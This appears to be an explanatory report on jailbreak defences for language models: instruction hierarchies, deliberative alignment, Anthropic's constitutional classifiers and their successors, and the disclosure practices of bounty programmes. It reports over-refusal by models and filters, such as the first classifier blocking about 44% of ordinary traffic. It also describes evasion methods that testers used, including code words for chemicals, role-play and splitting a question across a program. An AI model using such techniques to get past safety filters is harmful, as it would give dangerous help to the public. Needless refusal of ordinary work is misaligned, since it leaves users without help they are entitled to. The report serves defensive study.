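Wallace and colleagues made two kinds of training examples in 2024. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to respond as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. The compatible examples matter because a model that ignored customers altogether would be safe but not useful.

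The researchers deliberately included no jailbreaks in the training, yet the model's resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%. This suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden wordings. The training also made it refuse more harmless requests.

Guo and colleagues stated the rule precisely in 2026. Let B be the set of replies still allowed, beginning with every possible reply, and let C be the set that the next role's instructions permit. Going from the highest role to the lowest,

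new B = B ∩ C if any reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

Acme's developer limits the assistant to discussing kettles. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the assistant should give one, because it can do so and still discuss only kettles. It should ignore a request for football scores, since answering would break the developer's limit.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini to follow this rule by having a second model attack it. The attacker received the developer's instruction, wrote a message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break it, saw whether the attempt worked, and revised the message. GPT-5 Mini then trained on the result. As GPT-5 Mini improved, the attacker had to find messages that were harder to resist. A short program graded the answers, so the training left out jailbreaks for harmful content, on which even human judges disagree.

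The model's average success rate across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people attacked it and adapted to its replies, it followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%, so attackers still succeeded about one time in eight. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

The team also tried to prevent over-refusal by writing harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as asking for a password that the developer had said wasn't secret, and penalising the model for refusing them. On tests of this kind, the model's score rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00. On a similar test made from Tensor Trust, the online bank game, it went from 0.91 to 0.90. The training seems to have reduced over-refusal only on the kind of task the model practised.

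Ranking instructions can't settle every case on its own. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that must not share project details outside the organisation. The same email may be plain information in one conversation but amount to a request to share those details in another. The model has to work out which it is, without a label, before it can apply the ranking.

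### Training a model to reason about the rules

A reasoning model can also learn to check a request against a written policy before it answers. OpenAI researchers introduced this method as deliberative alignment. A strong model is given the request and the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and a reply. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains, a second model then trains on the request, the reasoning and the reply. The training data leaves out the policy, so the second model has to learn to recall and apply it.

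*STAR-1* (2025) applies the method with only about 1,000 examples. It sets out policies for eight categories of harm, based partly on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and rules for responding. A language model assigns every request to one or more categories, then reasons from the matching policies.

This approach is attractive because a rule can cover wordings that no example did. If a model first writes down what a football question in Morse code means and then checks whether the policy allows an answer, it is more likely to refuse the question. It can still misread the message or reach the wrong conclusion, as the Wharton team's results with three reasoning models suggest. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* traces some of the unsafe behaviour that survives this training to the base model.

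### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks puts filters around the model without changing the model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allowed explanations of school chemistry and common medicines but blocked help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals.

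A model without safety training generated requests and answers for each item on the list. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless conversations. They then trained two classifiers on this data. One checked the user's message. The other checked the reply as the model generated it, estimating at every token how likely the full reply was to be harmful, and cut it off if the estimate got too high. If the rules change, Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

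In tests of the first version, 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. However, this version also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

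Many of the best entries exploited the marking scheme rather than getting past the filter. Testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had triggered. A vendor therefore has to retest the whole product as well as the classifier.

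An improved version was much more practical. The researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could have been chance. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

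Anthropic then invited the public to try to jailbreak the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the method, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for the first five days. In the last two days, four entrants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. They used codes and role-play, and replaced chemical names with harmless words.

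The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them after the first success. But the contest lasted only a week, and someone seeking a weapon might be more patient than people competing for a prize.

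### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a basic flaw. The two classifiers checked the message and the reply separately, so an attacker could set up a code in the message and have the model answer in it. One group of testers had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked like a recipe to the filter. Attackers could also scatter pieces of a question through a long computer program and ask the model to reassemble them.

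These tricks made the model less competent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% with one such attack and 49% with another. The second result worried the researchers more because it suggested that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic responded with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the user's message. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, this check is a probe that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe passes on about 5.5% of conversations, and the system then combines its score with the classifier's to make a decision.

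The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
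| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost has clearly fallen. The final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The gain in security is less certain because the counts of serious jailbreaks are so small. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would still have found one serious jailbreak or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final design and the two-stage design could easily be luck.

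Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. But in the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the fall was about a third.

No tester in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the last two designs, but experts outside the bounty broke the two-stage version using automated tools and a lot of effort. This result appears only in a footnote of the paper, though it is probably the best evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

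### The price of a false alarm

As with Fable 5's new classifier, false alarms can far outnumber attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of those but also 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

In general, if p is the share of harmful requests, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the number of harmless requests blocked for each harmful one is

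(1 − p) × f/(p × c)

Raising the catch rate c from 90% to 99% only lowers this number from about 56 to 50. Reducing false alarms lowers it much more. A filter that blocked only 0.05% of all traffic, as Anthropic's did, would stop 500 requests in the million. If 99 of those were harmful, about 400 would be harmless, or four for each harmful one.

Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on the subject. Fifty may be quite reasonable to stop one person getting help with a biological weapon, but even one would be excessive to stop someone getting a football score. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens to the blocked request. Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model, which is less annoying than a flat refusal.

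The average false-alarm rate doesn't show which users are blocked most often, though. The 2025 classifiers blocked harmless questions about chemistry more often than other questions. In the example, if all 5,000 false alarms fell on the 10,000 requests that chemists sent, the filter would block half of their requests, and the average user wouldn't notice.

Other defences have similar drawbacks. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, tested nine of them on 11 models. Some reduced harmful replies but made the models worse at ordinary tasks, and some turned safe replies into harmful ones. They also found that a low attack success rate may only mean that the model failed to understand a disguised request. A vendor retesting a fix could mistake that for safety, and the same attack could then work on a more capable model.

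### Whether fixes last

One way to judge a fix is by how much effort the next jailbreak takes. Testers found four universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's separate classifiers and estimated that they took 27 hours each on average. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. That much work is an obstacle to a casual attacker, but not to an organised group. The UK AI Security Institute's single-message jailbreak of Fable 5 took only hours, though it concerned hacking rather than weapons.

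Independent tests show large differences between vendors. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI argues that the public is only as safe as the least secure of these models allows. That is fair if the models are about equally capable, because an attacker can then use whichever is cheapest to jailbreak.

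In November 2026, jailbreaks still sometimes worked on the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Vendors that watch for repeated attempts could close the account before then, so a low success rate gives more protection when combined with monitoring.

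None of these figures covers a single fix over time, so they don't show how long fixes last. The older cases that do are discouraging. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard against known templates failed when users added typos, and Mindgard reported that slightly changed versions of the missing-photo prompt still worked after OpenAI added protection.

Critics conclude that vendors patch wordings and leave the causes alone, which is largely true of quick blocks, since their purpose is speed. It is less true of the exchange classifier, which removed a weakness that many different codes had exploited, or of the instruction hierarchy, which helped against jailbreaks that weren't in its training. But neither fix removes the underlying problem that Wei and colleagues described. The model still has the knowledge and still understands more ways of asking for it than anyone can list.

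As Xu and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one way through, so research on attacks has run well ahead of research on defences. Retraining is expensive and has to be repeated for each model, while checks made during use slow every conversation. Anthropic's probe is encouraging because it takes little compute and so adds very little delay, at least for the few subjects it covers.

### Slow replies, secrecy and legal risk

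People who report jailbreaks often complain that nobody answers. *Jailbreaking Claude Opus 4.6 Extended Thinking* (2026) says Anthropic acknowledged none of six notices sent through its bounty and several email addresses over 27 days in March and early spring, though this is one side's account. Mindgard also waited more than a month for a reply from OpenAI, and got only an automated message from xAI.

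Vendors' published rules suggest part of the reason a report might wait. Anthropic wants jailbreak reports to come through one central channel, and OpenAI's safety and security teams pass each other reports that arrive in the wrong programme. A report about a narrow jailbreak may fit none of the categories that earn money. Still, sending an automatic receipt and a one-line decision would take a large company very little effort.

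Another complaint is about secrecy. Anthropic's bounty requires a confidentiality agreement, and participants can't publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a confidentiality agreement. In conventional security, researchers commonly publish a flaw once a fix is available, so that others can learn from the flaw and check the fix. Anthropic cites the benefits of responsible disclosure when it explains why Fable 5 should help people find software flaws.

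There is a case for restricting what people publish about jailbreaks more than what they publish about software flaws. A software company can repair a flaw completely before anyone describes it, while a published jailbreak may still work with a few changes, or on another company's model. This is a strong argument for restricting jailbreaks that involve biological weapons. But under such restrictions, outsiders can't easily check whether a vendor's fix worked, and the vendor decides what they may say about it.

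Researchers who stay outside these programmes keep their freedom to publish but take more risk. To test a safeguard, they usually have to send requests that the vendor's rules forbid, and the vendor may suspend their account, as happened during GAO's test. They may also fear being sued. Many security bounties include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. For jailbreaks, Anthropic authorises accepted participants to attack a designated copy of the model. This protects those participants, but other researchers don't know how the company would treat them.
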